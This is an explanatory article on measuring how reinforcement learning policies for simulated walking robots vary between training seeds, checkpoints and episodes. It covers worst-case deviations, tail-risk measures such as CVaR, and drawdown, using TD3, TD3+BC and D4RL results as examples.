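# Measuring how much reinforcement learning policies vary between seeds, episodes and training checkpoints, and what this means for predictable robots

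## Background: how a policy is trained, and where its performance varies

In reinforcement learning, a controller receives a numerical reward for each action, and a training algorithm adjusts the controller to collect more reward in future. In robotics, the controller is usually a neural network that maps what the robot senses to what it does next. This mapping is called a policy. Researchers mostly judge a policy by its average score over a handful of attempts, but two policies with the same average can differ greatly in how consistently they behave from one attempt to the next. A policy can also improve and then get worse during training, and repeating the training from scratch can produce a different policy.

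Suppose two policies for a walking robot both average 4,500 points. Policy A scores 4,500 every time. Policy B scores 4,950 in nine attempts out of ten and 450 in the tenth, because the robot falls over within the first second. Someone who watches three attempts by B will probably see no fall (the chance is 0.9³, or 73%) and notice only that it walks faster than A. An owner who runs B ten times has a 65% chance of at least one fall. If a fall means a broken leg joint, or 40 kilograms of machine landing on somebody, the owner will care which policy is installed but can't use the average score to choose between them.

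### A walking robot as the example

Those scores are realistic for Walker2D, a standard test in this field that simulates a two-legged robot. According to the Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* documentation, the robot has seven body parts joined by six hinges and moves only in a vertical plane. Every 0.008 seconds, the policy receives 17 numbers (the height and tilt of the torso, the joint angles, and the matching velocities) and outputs six torques between −1 and 1. The reward for that step is 1 point for staying upright, plus the forward speed in metres per second, minus a very small penalty for large torques.

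An episode, or rollout, is one complete attempt. In Walker2D it ends when the torso drops below 0.8 metres, rises above 2 metres or tilts by more than one radian, and otherwise after 1,000 steps, which is eight seconds. An episode's return is the sum of its rewards. A robot that stands still for eight seconds collects about 1,000 points, and one that walks at 3.6 metres per second collects about 4,600. Whether an episode ends in a fall or at the time limit matters for training. *Gymnasium* (2024), the paper on the software library that contains Walker2D, calls a fall a termination, after which no more reward is available, and the time limit a truncation, which arbitrarily cuts off a walk that could have continued.

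A checkpoint is a saved copy of the policy's parameters from one moment in training. An evaluation is a set of episodes run with one fixed checkpoint, usually summarized by their mean return. A seed is the number that starts a random-number generator. Training runs and evaluations each have a seed, but the two seeds serve different purposes.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises researchers to save the seed, the code version and the environment version with every run. The environment version is easy to neglect. In versions 2 to 4 of Walker2D, the left foot had a friction value of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9. Version 5 gave both feet a value of 1.9, so a policy trained in an older version controls a slightly different robot in the new one.

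### Learning online, offline and by copying

In online reinforcement learning, the policy acts in the environment and learns from the results. In offline reinforcement learning, the algorithm learns from a fixed dataset of recorded steps, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state, without interacting with the environment. Behaviour cloning also uses a dataset but ignores the rewards, and trains the policy by supervised learning to reproduce the recorded action for each recorded state. A cloned policy's performance therefore depends heavily on how good the recorded behaviour was.

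Most of the algorithms that matter here train two networks side by side. The actor is the policy. The critic, or value function, estimates $Q(s,a)$, the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. It learns from its own later estimates, by moving $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s')),$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the next state, $\pi(s')$ is the action the policy would take there, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, commonly 0.99. The discount makes a reward 100 steps ahead count for about 37% of an immediate one. For the walker that is 0.8 seconds, so training puts most of its weight on the near future, while the published return adds up all eight seconds equally. The actor improves by shifting its actions in whatever direction the critic rates more highly.

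The critic's estimates contain errors, and an actor trained to maximize them tends to choose actions whose values are overestimated. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) showed that these overestimates are large on Walker2D and proposed an algorithm, TD3, to limit them. TD3 trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates in the target. It updates the actor once for every two critic updates, so that the critic's estimates can settle. It also adds a little random noise to the action in the target, which keeps the actor from exploiting narrow spikes in the critic's estimates.

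TD3 is an online algorithm. During training it adds noise to the policy's actions so that the robot tries new things, stores every step in a buffer, and learns from minibatches, which are small random samples of that buffer. Fujimoto and colleagues trained for a million steps and evaluated the policy every 5,000 steps, over ten episodes without exploration noise. They reported a best average return of 4,683 over ten seeds on Walker2D, with a standard deviation of 540 between runs.

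Running TD3 on a fixed dataset mostly fails. When the critic overrates an action online, the robot sooner or later tries that action and the disappointing result goes into the buffer. Offline, nobody tries it and the error stays. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by penalising the policy for leaving the dataset's actions. Their algorithm, TD3+BC, gives the policy a score on every recorded step and chooses the policy with the highest average score over the whole dataset. The score on one step is

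$$\lambda\, Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s)-a)^2.$$

Here $s$ is the recorded state and $a$ is the action recorded with it. $\pi(s)$ is the action the policy would take in that state, and $Q(s,\pi(s))$ is the critic's estimate of the return from that action. The squared term, which is the behaviour-cloning part, grows as the policy's action moves away from the recorded one. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between this term and the critic's estimate.

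A fixed $\lambda$ would balance the two terms differently on every task, because $Q$ grows with the size of the rewards and the squared term does not. Fujimoto and Gu therefore set $\lambda = \alpha / \text{mean}|Q|$, with $\alpha = 2.5$. A walker that earns 4.6 points a step has a $Q$ of roughly 460, which gives a $\lambda$ of about 0.005. Moving one joint's torque a distance $\delta$ from the recorded value raises the objective only if the critic predicts a gain in $Q$ larger than a fraction $\delta^2/\alpha$ of its average. The threshold is 0.4% for a change of 0.1 and 40% for a change of 1.

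The only other change to TD3 is to rescale each of the 17 sensed values to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the dataset. TD3, which trains online, and TD3+BC, which trains offline, are therefore nearly the same algorithm. Comparing them helps test whether offline training itself makes policies less steady, as Fujimoto and Gu reported.

### D4RL and its normalised score

Researchers need shared datasets to compare offline algorithms. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) supplied a collection that became the usual benchmark. Its walking tasks come in five types, with data from soft actor-critic (SAC), another online algorithm, at different stages of training. The table gives Fujimoto and Gu's mean normalised scores on Walker2D for two releases of the datasets, v0 and v2.

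| Dataset | Where the data come from | Behaviour cloning, v0 | TD3+BC, v0 | TD3+BC, v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | an untrained policy | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Medium | a SAC policy whose training stopped early | 11.4 | 79.7 | 83.7 |
| Medium-replay | everything SAC recorded on its way to the medium level | 8.3 | 25.2 | 81.8 |
| Medium-expert | expert and weaker data in equal parts | 12.0 | 101.1 | 110.1 |
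| Expert | a fully trained policy | 56.0 | 105.7 | 110.2 |

The normalised score is

$$100 \times \frac{\text{mean return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}},$$

so 0 matches a policy that acts at random and 100 matches the expert. The expert's mean return on Walker2D is 4,592 and the random policy's is close to zero, which makes one point of normalised score worth about 46 points of return. Scores above 100 are possible. All five dataset types share the same two reference values, as *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes, so a score of 80 on the medium data means 80% of the way to the expert and has nothing to do with how good the medium data were.

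In the medium-replay row, the same algorithm goes from 25 to 82 when only the dataset release changes, so a score without its release number is close to useless. Another caution is that the formula starts from a mean, so policies A and B, which have equal averages, would both score 98.

### Between runs, between checkpoints, between episodes

*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes variation across training runs, variation over time within one run, and variation across rollouts of one fixed policy. People often call all three "variance", which causes a lot of confusion because each has its own sources and matters to different people.

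**Between training runs.** Repeating the training with a new seed changes the initial weights, the order of minibatches, the exploration noise and the states from which the simulated robot starts its episodes. Graphics processors add a little more variation, since some of their arithmetic is not exactly repeatable by default. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied these sources separately on the Atari game Breakout. They first controlled every source, until separate runs ended with identical network weights, and then let one source vary at a time in groups of five runs. Single sources could change performance substantially. They attribute this to a feedback loop in which a small early difference changes what the policy does, which changes the data it learns from, which changes the policy again.

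Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, tested whether some initial weights lead to better scores than others on five simulated control tasks with camera images as input. They started pairs of runs from the same initial weights and the same early experience, left everything else random, and found almost no correlation between the two scores. The results would be consistent if changing the initial weights can alter the course of training but does not determine whether the run turns out well. Runs can differ greatly. Among 40 runs on a walker task, a few never learned to walk.

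Performance varies between checkpoints of one run partly because each update uses a random minibatch, and a different draw would have produced a slightly different policy. In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) took one checkpoint, applied the update from each of many minibatches separately, and recorded the return of every resulting policy with exploration noise switched off. For PPO, a widely used online algorithm, the returns after an update had a standard deviation of 799 on a Walker2D task and 106 on a four-legged one. So performance can depend a good deal on when training stops, at least on some robots. Online training adds variation from exploration noise and new starting states. Offline training has neither, since its data never change, but its minibatches are still random.

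**Between episodes of one fixed policy.** After training, episodes still differ in their starting state. On a physical robot, they also differ in sensor noise and delay, and in the gap between the torque the policy commands and the torque the motor delivers. Some algorithms, such as SAC, train policies that sample their actions at random, which adds variation unless the evaluator turns sampling off. A robot's owner has one checkpoint from one run, so the variation they see is between episodes.

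Different kinds of variation can be hard to tell apart in measured data. If policy B is evaluated repeatedly over ten episodes, with its parameters unchanged, about 35% of the evaluations will contain no fall and give a score of 4,950, about 39% will contain one fall and give 4,500, and most of the rest will give 4,050 or less. On a training curve, this variation would look like an unstable algorithm. But Bjorck and colleagues found that, in their own evaluations, the noise from using a limited number of episodes was small compared with the differences between runs.

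### Why a deterministic policy still has variable returns

TD3 and TD3+BC both train deterministic policies, so the same 17 input values always produce the same six torques. The simulator is also deterministic. Returns still vary between episodes because Walker2D adds a random amount between −0.005 and 0.005 to every initial position and velocity. These small differences can grow as the policy responds to the robot's state and the resulting torques change that state.

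Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this growth on another simulated walker, Walker2D. They used a deterministic policy and changed only the torso's starting angle, by up to 0.0005 degrees either way. After 50 steps the episodes had clearly diverged, and their total rewards differed significantly. Walker2D's ordinary starting noise tilts the torso by up to 0.29 degrees, more than 500 times as much.

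The standard measure of this sensitivity is the maximal Lyapunov exponent, written $\kappa$ here. If two episodes start a tiny distance $d_0$ apart, then after $t$ steps their distance is roughly

$$d_t \approx d_0\, e^{\kappa t}.$$

A negative $\kappa$ means that the two trajectories converge, and a positive $\kappa$ means that they separate exponentially until the limits of the robot's motion stop the growth. When $\kappa$ is positive, measuring the starting state ten times more precisely extends the forecast by only $2.3/\kappa$ steps. Young and Pugeault estimated the exponent for policies from three algorithms, including TD3. Under TD3 it was negative in simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and positive for the walker and for a running robot modelled on a cheetah. With no torques it was zero in every task, so the sensitivity came from the trained policy and the body together.

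Episodes can diverge and still have the same return, as when two walks are out of step but equally fast. Young and Pugeault tested rewards separately and found that they also diverged on the walker and cheetah tasks. Their episodes all ran for 1,000 steps, whereas in Walker2D a fall ends the episode, so an initial difference too small to see can determine whether the robot collects reward for eight seconds or for one.

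Nagarajan and colleagues point out that 100 episodes of a deterministic policy in a deterministic game are 100 copies of one episode if they all start from the same state, so they gave each evaluation episode its own starting state. An evaluator who skips this step will measure zero spread between episodes for both policy A and policy B.

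## Computing worst-episode and worst-period deviations

Fujimoto and Gu noticed that an offline-trained policy could perform reasonably on average and still do badly in some episodes, so they plotted two worst-case deviations for each algorithm. The worst-episode deviation compares the worst of the ten episodes in a run's last evaluation with their mean. The worst-period deviation compares the worst of a run's last ten evaluations with their mean.

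They call both figures a "percent difference" and give no formula, either in the main text or in the appendix. The natural reading is

$$D = 100 \times \frac{\text{minimum} - \text{mean}}{\text{mean}},$$

with the minimum and the mean taken from the same ten numbers. A result of 0% means that all ten were equal. If returns can't be negative, the lowest possible result is −100%. Someone else might compare the minimum with the mean of the other nine numbers, or with the median, and would get a somewhat larger gap from the same data, so it's worth printing the formula.

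Fujimoto and Gu trained each algorithm for 1 million steps and evaluated it every 5,000 steps over ten episodes, for 200 evaluations per run. An evaluator who wants both the worst-episode and worst-period deviations has to save the return of every evaluation episode. Many training scripts log only the mean of each evaluation, and the worst episode can't be recovered from that.

### The worst episode of one evaluation

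The policies A and B in this section are new ones, with rounder returns than the two walkers in the background section, and this time A is the one with the bad episode. In ten episodes, policy A returns 100 nine times and 50 once. Policy B returns 93, 94, 94, 95, 95, 95, 95, 96, 96 and 97. Both have a mean of 95. Their worst-episode deviations are

$$D_A = 100 \times \frac{50-95}{95} = -47.4\%, \qquad D_B = 100 \times \frac{93-95}{95} = -2.1\%.$$

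So the measure separates two policies that the average can't tell apart. It is much less good at tracking how often a policy fails. Suppose that a failed episode always returns 50 and a good one 100, and vary the number of failures:

| Failures in ten episodes | Mean return | Worst-episode deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0% |
| 1 | 95 | −47.4% |
| 2 | 90 | −44.4% |
| 5 | 75 | −33.3% |
| 9 | 55 | −9.1% |
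| 10 | 50 | 0% |

Once a policy has failed once, each further failure makes the deviation smaller, because it lowers the mean towards the minimum. A policy that fails every time scores 0%, the best possible value. Ranking policies by deviation alone can therefore put the worst one first, so the mean should be reported alongside it.

The measure is almost useless on tasks where an episode either succeeds or fails. If success returns 1 and failure returns 0, a policy that succeeds in anywhere from one to nine of ten episodes gets −100%. This is the case in AntMaze, a set of D4RL tasks in which a four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze. The plain success rate is more informative for such tasks.

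### The worst of the last ten evaluations

Suppose that the last ten evaluations of a training run score 95, 96, 94, 95, 97, 60, 93, 95, 96 and 94. Their mean is 91.5, and the worst-period deviation is

$$100 \times \frac{60-91.5}{91.5} = -34.4\%.$$

With an evaluation every 5,000 steps, these ten fall between step 955,000 and step 1,000,000, about the last 5% of training. The 60 comes from the checkpoint at step 980,000. Stopping there would have produced a much worse policy than stopping 5,000 steps earlier or later. Fujimoto and Gu point out that this matters more in offline learning, where the evaluation is supposed to happen only once. A researcher training online who dislikes the current policy can go back to an earlier checkpoint or keep training.

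The order of the ten scores does not affect the result. If the 60 had come last, the deviation would still be −34.4%, even though the run would have ended on its worst policy. Measures of decline such as drawdown, which the next section covers, do depend on order.

Each of the ten scores is the mean return of ten episodes, and averaging can hide failures. If every evaluation contained nine returns of 100 and one of 50, all ten scores would be 95. The worst-period deviation would then be 0%, while the worst-episode deviation would be −47.4%.

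### The minimum falls as episodes are added

A mean settles down as the sample grows, but a minimum can only stay where it is or drop. The size of the effect is easy to work out if returns follow a normal distribution. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* gives the expected distance between the highest and lowest of $n$ values as 3.078 standard deviations for $n = 10$ and 5.015 for $n = 100$. The distribution is symmetric, so the minimum lies half that distance below the mean on average, which is 1.54 standard deviations for ten episodes and 2.51 for a hundred. For other sample sizes, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, offer the approximation

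$$(0.2069 \ln \ln n + 0.942)^4,$$

which gives 1.54 and 2.50 for the same two cases and 3.24 for a thousand episodes. The last column of the next table applies these gaps to one unchanged policy whose returns have a mean of 95 and a standard deviation of 5.

| Episodes in the evaluation | Expected gap from mean to minimum, in standard deviations | Expected worst-episode deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | −6.1% |
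| 10 | 1.54 | −8.1% |
| 50 | 2.25 | −11.8% |
| 100 | 2.51 | −13.2% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | −17.1% |

Someone who runs 100 episodes will thus report the same policy as less steady than someone who runs ten. The minimum of ten episodes is also noisy. Its standard deviation is about 0.59 times the policy's standard deviation across episodes, or roughly three percentage points here, so two evaluations of the same policy could easily give −5% and −11%.

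Falls make this worse, because returns with occasional falls are far from normally distributed. If a policy falls in 1% of its episodes, a ten-episode evaluation has a 90% chance of containing no fall, in which case the deviation will look misleadingly small. With 100 episodes, there is a 63% chance of at least one fall, which would make the deviation much larger. A later section explains how to put a confidence bound on the failure rate instead.

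As the number of evaluations grows, the worst-period deviation drifts in the same way. In *Comparing Model-free and Model-based Algorithms for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Swazinna, Udluft and colleagues (2022) compared offline algorithms on simulated industrial control problems. Like Fujimoto and Gu, they worried that a mean hides the risk of stopping training at a bad moment, so they took the 10th percentile of the evaluations in the last 10% of training, with ten rollouts per evaluation and five seeds. This measure avoids most of the drift because a percentile approaches a fixed value as the sample grows, but it reveals little about the very worst checkpoint.

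### Means near zero, and normalised scores

Dividing by the mean makes small differences look large when the mean is itself small. On the Walker2D dataset recorded from an untrained policy, Fujimoto and Gu's TD3+BC averaged 1.4 normalised points, with a standard deviation of 1.6 between seeds. An evaluation one point below that average would have a deviation of −71%. On the expert dataset, where TD3+BC averaged 105.7, the same gap would be a deviation of −0.9%. A bar chart of these percentages would make a policy that can't walk look very unstable because it fell over slightly sooner in one evaluation.

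The formula is undefined when the mean is exactly zero. TD3+BC scored 0.0 across all seeds on one of the large AntMaze datasets and 0.2 on another, which is what a single success in 500 episodes would produce. A negative mean reverses the sign, so a mean of −100 and a worst return of −150 give +50% instead of −50%. Dividing by the absolute value of the mean corrects the sign, but the result still becomes very large when the mean is close to zero. For poor policies, it is better to report the gap in points.

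Normalising the returns changes the percentages too. Suppose that a policy has a mean of 3,000 and a worst episode of 2,000, which is a deviation of −33%. If a random policy scores 1,000 on this task and an expert 5,000, the normalised values are 50 and 25, and the deviation becomes −50%. In general, for a raw mean $M$ and a random policy's return $R$,

$$D_{\text{normalised}} = D_{\text{raw}} \times \frac{M}{M-R}.$$

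The expert's return cancels out. On Walker2D the correction is negligible because $R$ is close to zero.

The raw percentage is still misleading, because percentages need a meaningful zero and the zero of a reward function is mostly a design choice. On Walker2D, standing still earns about 1,000 points, so the drop from 3,000 to 2,000 is a third of the total but half of what the robot earned by walking. Removing the bonus for staying upright would make the same gaits look less steady.

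### Telling noise from real change

The worst-period deviation is meant to measure how much the policy changes late in training, but part of it comes from variation between episodes of a fixed policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the usual formula for the standard error of a mean, $s/\sqrt{N}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the individual values and $N$ is their number. If policy A has a 10% chance of returning 50 in any episode and otherwise returns 100, then $s$ is 15 and a ten-episode mean has a standard error of 4.7.

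If we freeze A's parameters and evaluate it ten times, the lowest score will be about 87 on average. This gives a worst-period deviation of around −8%, even though the policy did not change. The same procedure gives about −0.6% for policy B.

When returns are normal, noise alone produces a worst-period deviation about a third as large as the worst-episode deviation, because a ten-episode mean varies $\sqrt{10}$ times less than a single episode. A much larger worst-period deviation needs another explanation.

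Whether chance could explain the 60 in the earlier example depends on how the policy fails. For policy A, a score of 60 requires eight failures in ten episodes, which has a probability of about 1 in 2.7 million. A policy that returns 100 in 95% of episodes and 0 in the rest also averages 95, but it needs only four failures to score 60 or less. The chance of that is about 0.1% per evaluation and 1% over ten evaluations. Fujimoto and Gu's main experiment had 15 datasets and five seeds, or 75 runs per algorithm. With 75 runs of such a policy, the chance of seeing at least one dip this deep would be slightly above 50%.

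The ten individual returns behind the low score are the easiest evidence to obtain. Six returns of 100 and four of 0 could be bad luck, but ten returns near 60 almost certainly mean the policy itself was worse at that point, because a policy that usually scores 95 is very unlikely to produce them by chance.

The evaluator can check whether the dip at step 980,000 was noise by running that checkpoint and its neighbours from steps 975,000 and 985,000 for at least 100 new episodes each. The new average should exclude the original ten episodes, because the evaluator picked this checkpoint for their low scores. If the checkpoint now scores 95, the dip was noise. If it stays near 60 while its neighbours score 95, the policy did get worse and then recover. The new score may well fall between 60 and 95, because the lowest of ten evaluations usually reflects some bad luck as well as any real drop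 in performance.

All three checkpoints should start from the same list of starting states, so that none of them gets an easier set. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, did this on a large scale when they studied how performance rises and falls during training: they re-evaluated every checkpoint from the same 500 starting states. If two checkpoints both have standard deviation $s$ and their returns from the same starting state have correlation $\rho$, the standard error of the difference between their means is

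$$s\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{N}}.$$

With $s = 15$ and no correlation, this is 6.7 points for ten episodes each, 2.1 for 100 and 0.95 for 500. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the last figure to 0.67. It is unclear how much correlation to expect on a walker. Young and Pugeault found that tiny differences in the starting state grow quickly there, and a small difference between two policies' parameters probably has a similar effect. If so, precision has to come mostly from the number of episodes.

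Running 500 episodes for each of 200 checkpoints means 100,000 episodes per run, which is feasible in a fast simulator but not on hardware. It makes sense to concentrate the repeats where the scores are noisiest. *JustRUA* (2026), a study of language-model agents that operate robots, faced the same problem, since one episode could use several million input tokens and the full evaluation took 2,100 episodes. It kept all 42 tasks but ran 23 of them on four layouts each and the other 19 on one. The 23 tasks had a history of both successes and failures and had shown the highest variance in earlier rounds. The resulting 111 episodes gave a steadier total than three episodes of every task, which would have taken 126. Because some layouts were noticeably harder than others, the study fixed them in advance and used the same ones for every system it compared. A worst-period measurement can apply the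 same approach by re-running the few checkpoints with suspicious scores and some ordinary ones as a control.

### Settings to report with either number

The following table lists the settings that change the two deviations, with Fujimoto and Gu's choices where they gave them. CQL (conservative Q-learning) is one of the offline algorithms they compared with TD3+BC.

| Setting | Choice by Fujimoto and Gu | Effect on the deviations |
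|---|---|---|
| Episodes per evaluation | 10 | More episodes lower the worst episode but steady the mean of each evaluation |
| Evaluations compared, and their spacing | The last 10, at 5,000-step intervals | A longer window catches more dips |
| Training seeds, and how to combine them | 5 seeds; method of combining not given for the deviations | Pooling 50 episodes puts the minimum 2.25 standard deviations below the mean, against 1.54 for an average of five separate minima |
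| Raw or normalised returns | Not given for the deviations | Multiplies the percentage by $M/(M-R)$ |
| Starting states | Not given whether all evaluations shared them | New states add noise to comparisons between checkpoints |
| Rule for choosing actions | Deterministic for TD3 and TD3+BC; for CQL, the best of 10 sampled actions | Sampling can add spread between episodes |
| Dataset and software versions | D4RL v0, Gym 0.17.0, MuJoCo 1.50 | Can change the policy, the simulated robot or both |

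The method of combining seeds greatly affects even ordinary error bars. For TD3+BC on the v2 medium-replay data for Walker2D, Fujimoto and Gu reported 81.8 ± 5.5. Beeson and Montana (2022), in *Improving TD3-BC*, reported 82.5 ± 13.6 for the same algorithm and data. The means are close, but the spreads differ by a factor of 2.5. Fujimoto and Gu averaged each seed's last ten evaluations, then took the standard deviation over the five seeds. Beeson and Montana took it over all 50 evaluations, ten from each seed, so their figure also includes variation within each seed. Some of the gap could also be chance, since each result comes from only five seeds.

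The rule for choosing actions is easy to get wrong. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026), a study of evaluation on procedurally generated video games, warns that evaluation code labelled deterministic can still sample an action at every step, so the rule has to be checked in the code itself. It also warns against a commonly logged score, the running mean of recent training episodes, because it averages over several versions of the policy instead of measuring a single checkpoint. On Walker2D, a running mean over 100 full-length episodes would span 100,000 steps, so a dip lasting 5,000 steps would almost vanish from it.

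Software versions can also matter. When the developers of robomimic, a software framework for robot learning, re-ran TD3+BC and other offline algorithms, most results matched the published ones, but a few on HalfCheetah, a cheetah-like running robot, did not. They suspect a newer version of the simulator interface caused the differences.

If the evaluator publishes the individual returns, anyone can compute both deviations with whatever formula they prefer. Five seeds with ten evaluations per seed and ten episodes per evaluation produce 500 returns, which fit in a small text file.

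## Choosing among measures of spread, tail risk and decline

Both deviations in the previous section depend on the mean and the lowest of ten values. Other measures use the data differently, and the choice of measure can change which policy appears steadier. Under two of the most popular measures of spread, a policy that fails one time in ten can appear steadier than one that never fails.

### Two kinds of measure

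Measures of spread describe how far apart the returns lie. The most familiar is the standard deviation. The interquartile range (IQR) is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, so it covers only the middle half of the returns. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is

$$\text{MAD} = \text{median}\,\bigl|R_i - \text{median}(R)\bigr|,$$

where $R_i$ is the return of episode $i$. Half of the episodes lie within this distance of the median.

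Measures of tail risk describe how bad the bad outcomes are. The usual one comes from finance and is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). It is the mean of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[R \mid R \le \text{VaR}_\alpha(R)\bigr].$$

$\text{VaR}_\alpha$, the value at risk, is the $\alpha$-quantile, which for $\alpha = 0.1$ means the 10th percentile.

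Luo, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared nine measures of spread in *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* and explained how they differ from measures of risk. If every return rises by 10 points, the spread stays the same, but the CVaR rises by 10. A measure of spread therefore can't show whether a policy performs well, while CVaR depends on both the level of the returns and their spread. The difference between the mean and the CVaR, which they call the CVaR deviation, is a measure of spread for the bad tail only. For ten episodes and $\alpha = 0.1$, it equals the mean return minus the worst return, which is the worst-episode deviation before dividing by the mean.

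The next table applies these measures to policy A, which returned 100 in nine episodes and 50 in one, and policy B, whose ten returns lay between 93 and 97. The Gini deviation, another of the nine measures, is half the average gap between the returns of two randomly chosen episodes.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Policy that looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 95 | 95 | neither |
| IQR | 0 | 1.5 | A |
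| MAD | 0 | 1 | A |
| Standard deviation | 15 | 1.1 | B |
| Gini deviation | 4.5 | 0.6 | B |
| CVaR of the worst 10% | 50 | 93 | B |

For policy A, the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th percentile are all 100. The failed episode could have returned −5,000 without changing the IQR or the MAD.

The failure increases the standard deviation, but an unusually good episode would too. CVaR, unlike the standard deviation, distinguishes A from a policy that returns 90 nine times and 140 once. Both policies have a mean of 95 and a standard deviation of 15, but the second policy's worst return is 90.

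### Estimating the tail

With ten episodes, the worst 10% is one episode, so the CVaR equals the minimum return. CVaR has an advantage in larger samples because the expected minimum keeps falling as episodes are added, while for normally distributed returns the CVaR of the worst 10% settles at 1.75 standard deviations below the mean.

Ties can cause trouble. Suppose that a policy returns 50 in 5% of its episodes and 100 in the rest. Its 10th percentile is 100, and every return is at or below 100, so the formula above averages all the episodes and gives 97.5. The worst tenth really consists of equal numbers of 50s and 100s, with a mean of 75. Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, used a definition that handles this case correctly:

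$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \sup_{\eta}\ \mathbb{E}\!\left[\eta - \frac{\max(\eta - R,\,0)}{\alpha}\right].$$

Here $\eta$ is a threshold, and the expression is largest when $\eta$ is the $\alpha$-quantile. With $\eta = 100$, it gives $100 - 0.05 \times 50 / 0.1 = 75$. The study used a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot and reported mean and tail performance side by side, so readers can see whether a policy's better tail performance came with a lower average.

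An evaluator can get the same result by sorting the returns and averaging the lowest tenth. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, did this for safety costs, where the worst tenth is the highest. Their simulated robots incur a cost at each step that breaks a safety rule, such as entering a hazard, and have a budget of 25 per episode. Tetteh and Fleming ran each final policy for 100 episodes and averaged the ten highest episode costs. On three navigation tasks, with policies from five standard algorithms, this average was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget.

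A test on the mean cost can miss a heavy tail. In a later experiment, Tetteh and Fleming tried their own algorithm on a task where a robot pushes an object. The mean cost was 20, within the budget, but the tail cost was 204. The worst ten of the 100 episodes therefore accounted for almost all of the total cost. Tetteh and Fleming point out that each tail estimate rests on only ten episodes, and most of their results on three training seeds. They also read the tail cost together with the return, because a robot can avoid all hazards by not attempting the task.

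The system with the better mean can also have the worse tail. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, trained policies to defend a simulated computer network and counted how many machines the attacker controlled. Policies trained with a simple reward for keeping the attacker contained let it control 1.29 machines on average, against 1.41 for the simulator's standard reward. In the worst 5% of outcomes, the figures were 3.11 for the simple reward and 2.02 for the standard one. The paper concludes that simple rewards generally produce less risky policies, but on this network the standard reward did better in the worst outcomes.

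Some authors write the worst 10% as $\alpha = 0.1$ and others as $\alpha = 0.9$, so it is safer to state the tail in words.

### Decline during training

Chan and colleagues built a set of seven reliability measures from IQR and CVaR. Three of them describe how the score changes over time within one training run, and all three start from the list of evaluation scores $y_1, y_2, \dots$

The measure of spread over time uses the differences between neighbouring scores,

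$$y'_t = y_t - y_{t-1}.$$

A window slides along these differences, and the evaluator computes the IQR inside it. For short-term risk, the evaluator divides each difference by the number of training steps between the two evaluations, then takes the CVaR. This gives the average size of the worst sudden drops. Long-term risk is the CVaR of the drawdown, which is the distance below the highest score so far:

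$$\text{Drawdown}_T = y_T - \max_{t \le T} y_t.$$

The table below compares these measures on three short runs. The first is the series from the previous section, which stayed between 93 and 97 except for one score of 60. With so few values, the CVaR of the worst 10% is the worst value. The differences are per evaluation.

| Ten evaluation scores | IQR of differences | Worst difference | Worst drawdown | Worst-period deviation |
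|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, with one score of 60 | 4 | −37 | −37 | −34.4% |
| Falling by 4 each time, from 97 to 61 | 0 | −4 | −36 | −22.8% |
| Rising by 4 each time, from 61 to 97 | 0 | +4 | 0 | −22.8% |

The worst-period deviation doesn't depend on order, so it is the same for the falling run and the rising one. The IQR of differences gives both runs a perfect score. It is also barely affected by the dip to 60, since replacing the 60 with an ordinary 95 would only lower the IQR from 4 to 3. Of the four measures, only drawdown detects the slow decline.

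Chan and colleagues took differences between successive scores to avoid penalising improvement. A run that climbs from 0 to 5,000 points has a large spread in its raw scores even though it improved as intended. Differencing has no settings to tune and suits scores that follow a random walk, where each shock has a lasting effect. The alternative is to fit a trend and subtract it, which suits scores that fluctuate around a fixed trend.

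They used the augmented Dickey–Fuller test to check whether training curves from Atari games were random walks. The test rejected a random walk for 72% of the original curves and 92% of the differenced ones. They concluded that the original curves were mostly an accumulation of shocks. This seems a generous reading, since the test rejected a random walk for most of those curves too. If the scores are independent noise around a fixed level, differencing widens their spread by a factor of about 1.4.

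They also argue that the evaluation frequency biases only the long-term measure. But each score contains i.i.d. noise from its limited number of episodes, and this noise doesn't shrink when evaluations are closer together. The short-term measure divides the difference between consecutive scores by the number of steps between them, so evaluating every 1,000 steps instead of every 5,000 multiplies the noise's contribution by five and makes the short-term risk look worse. Runs compared on either measure should therefore share an evaluation schedule.

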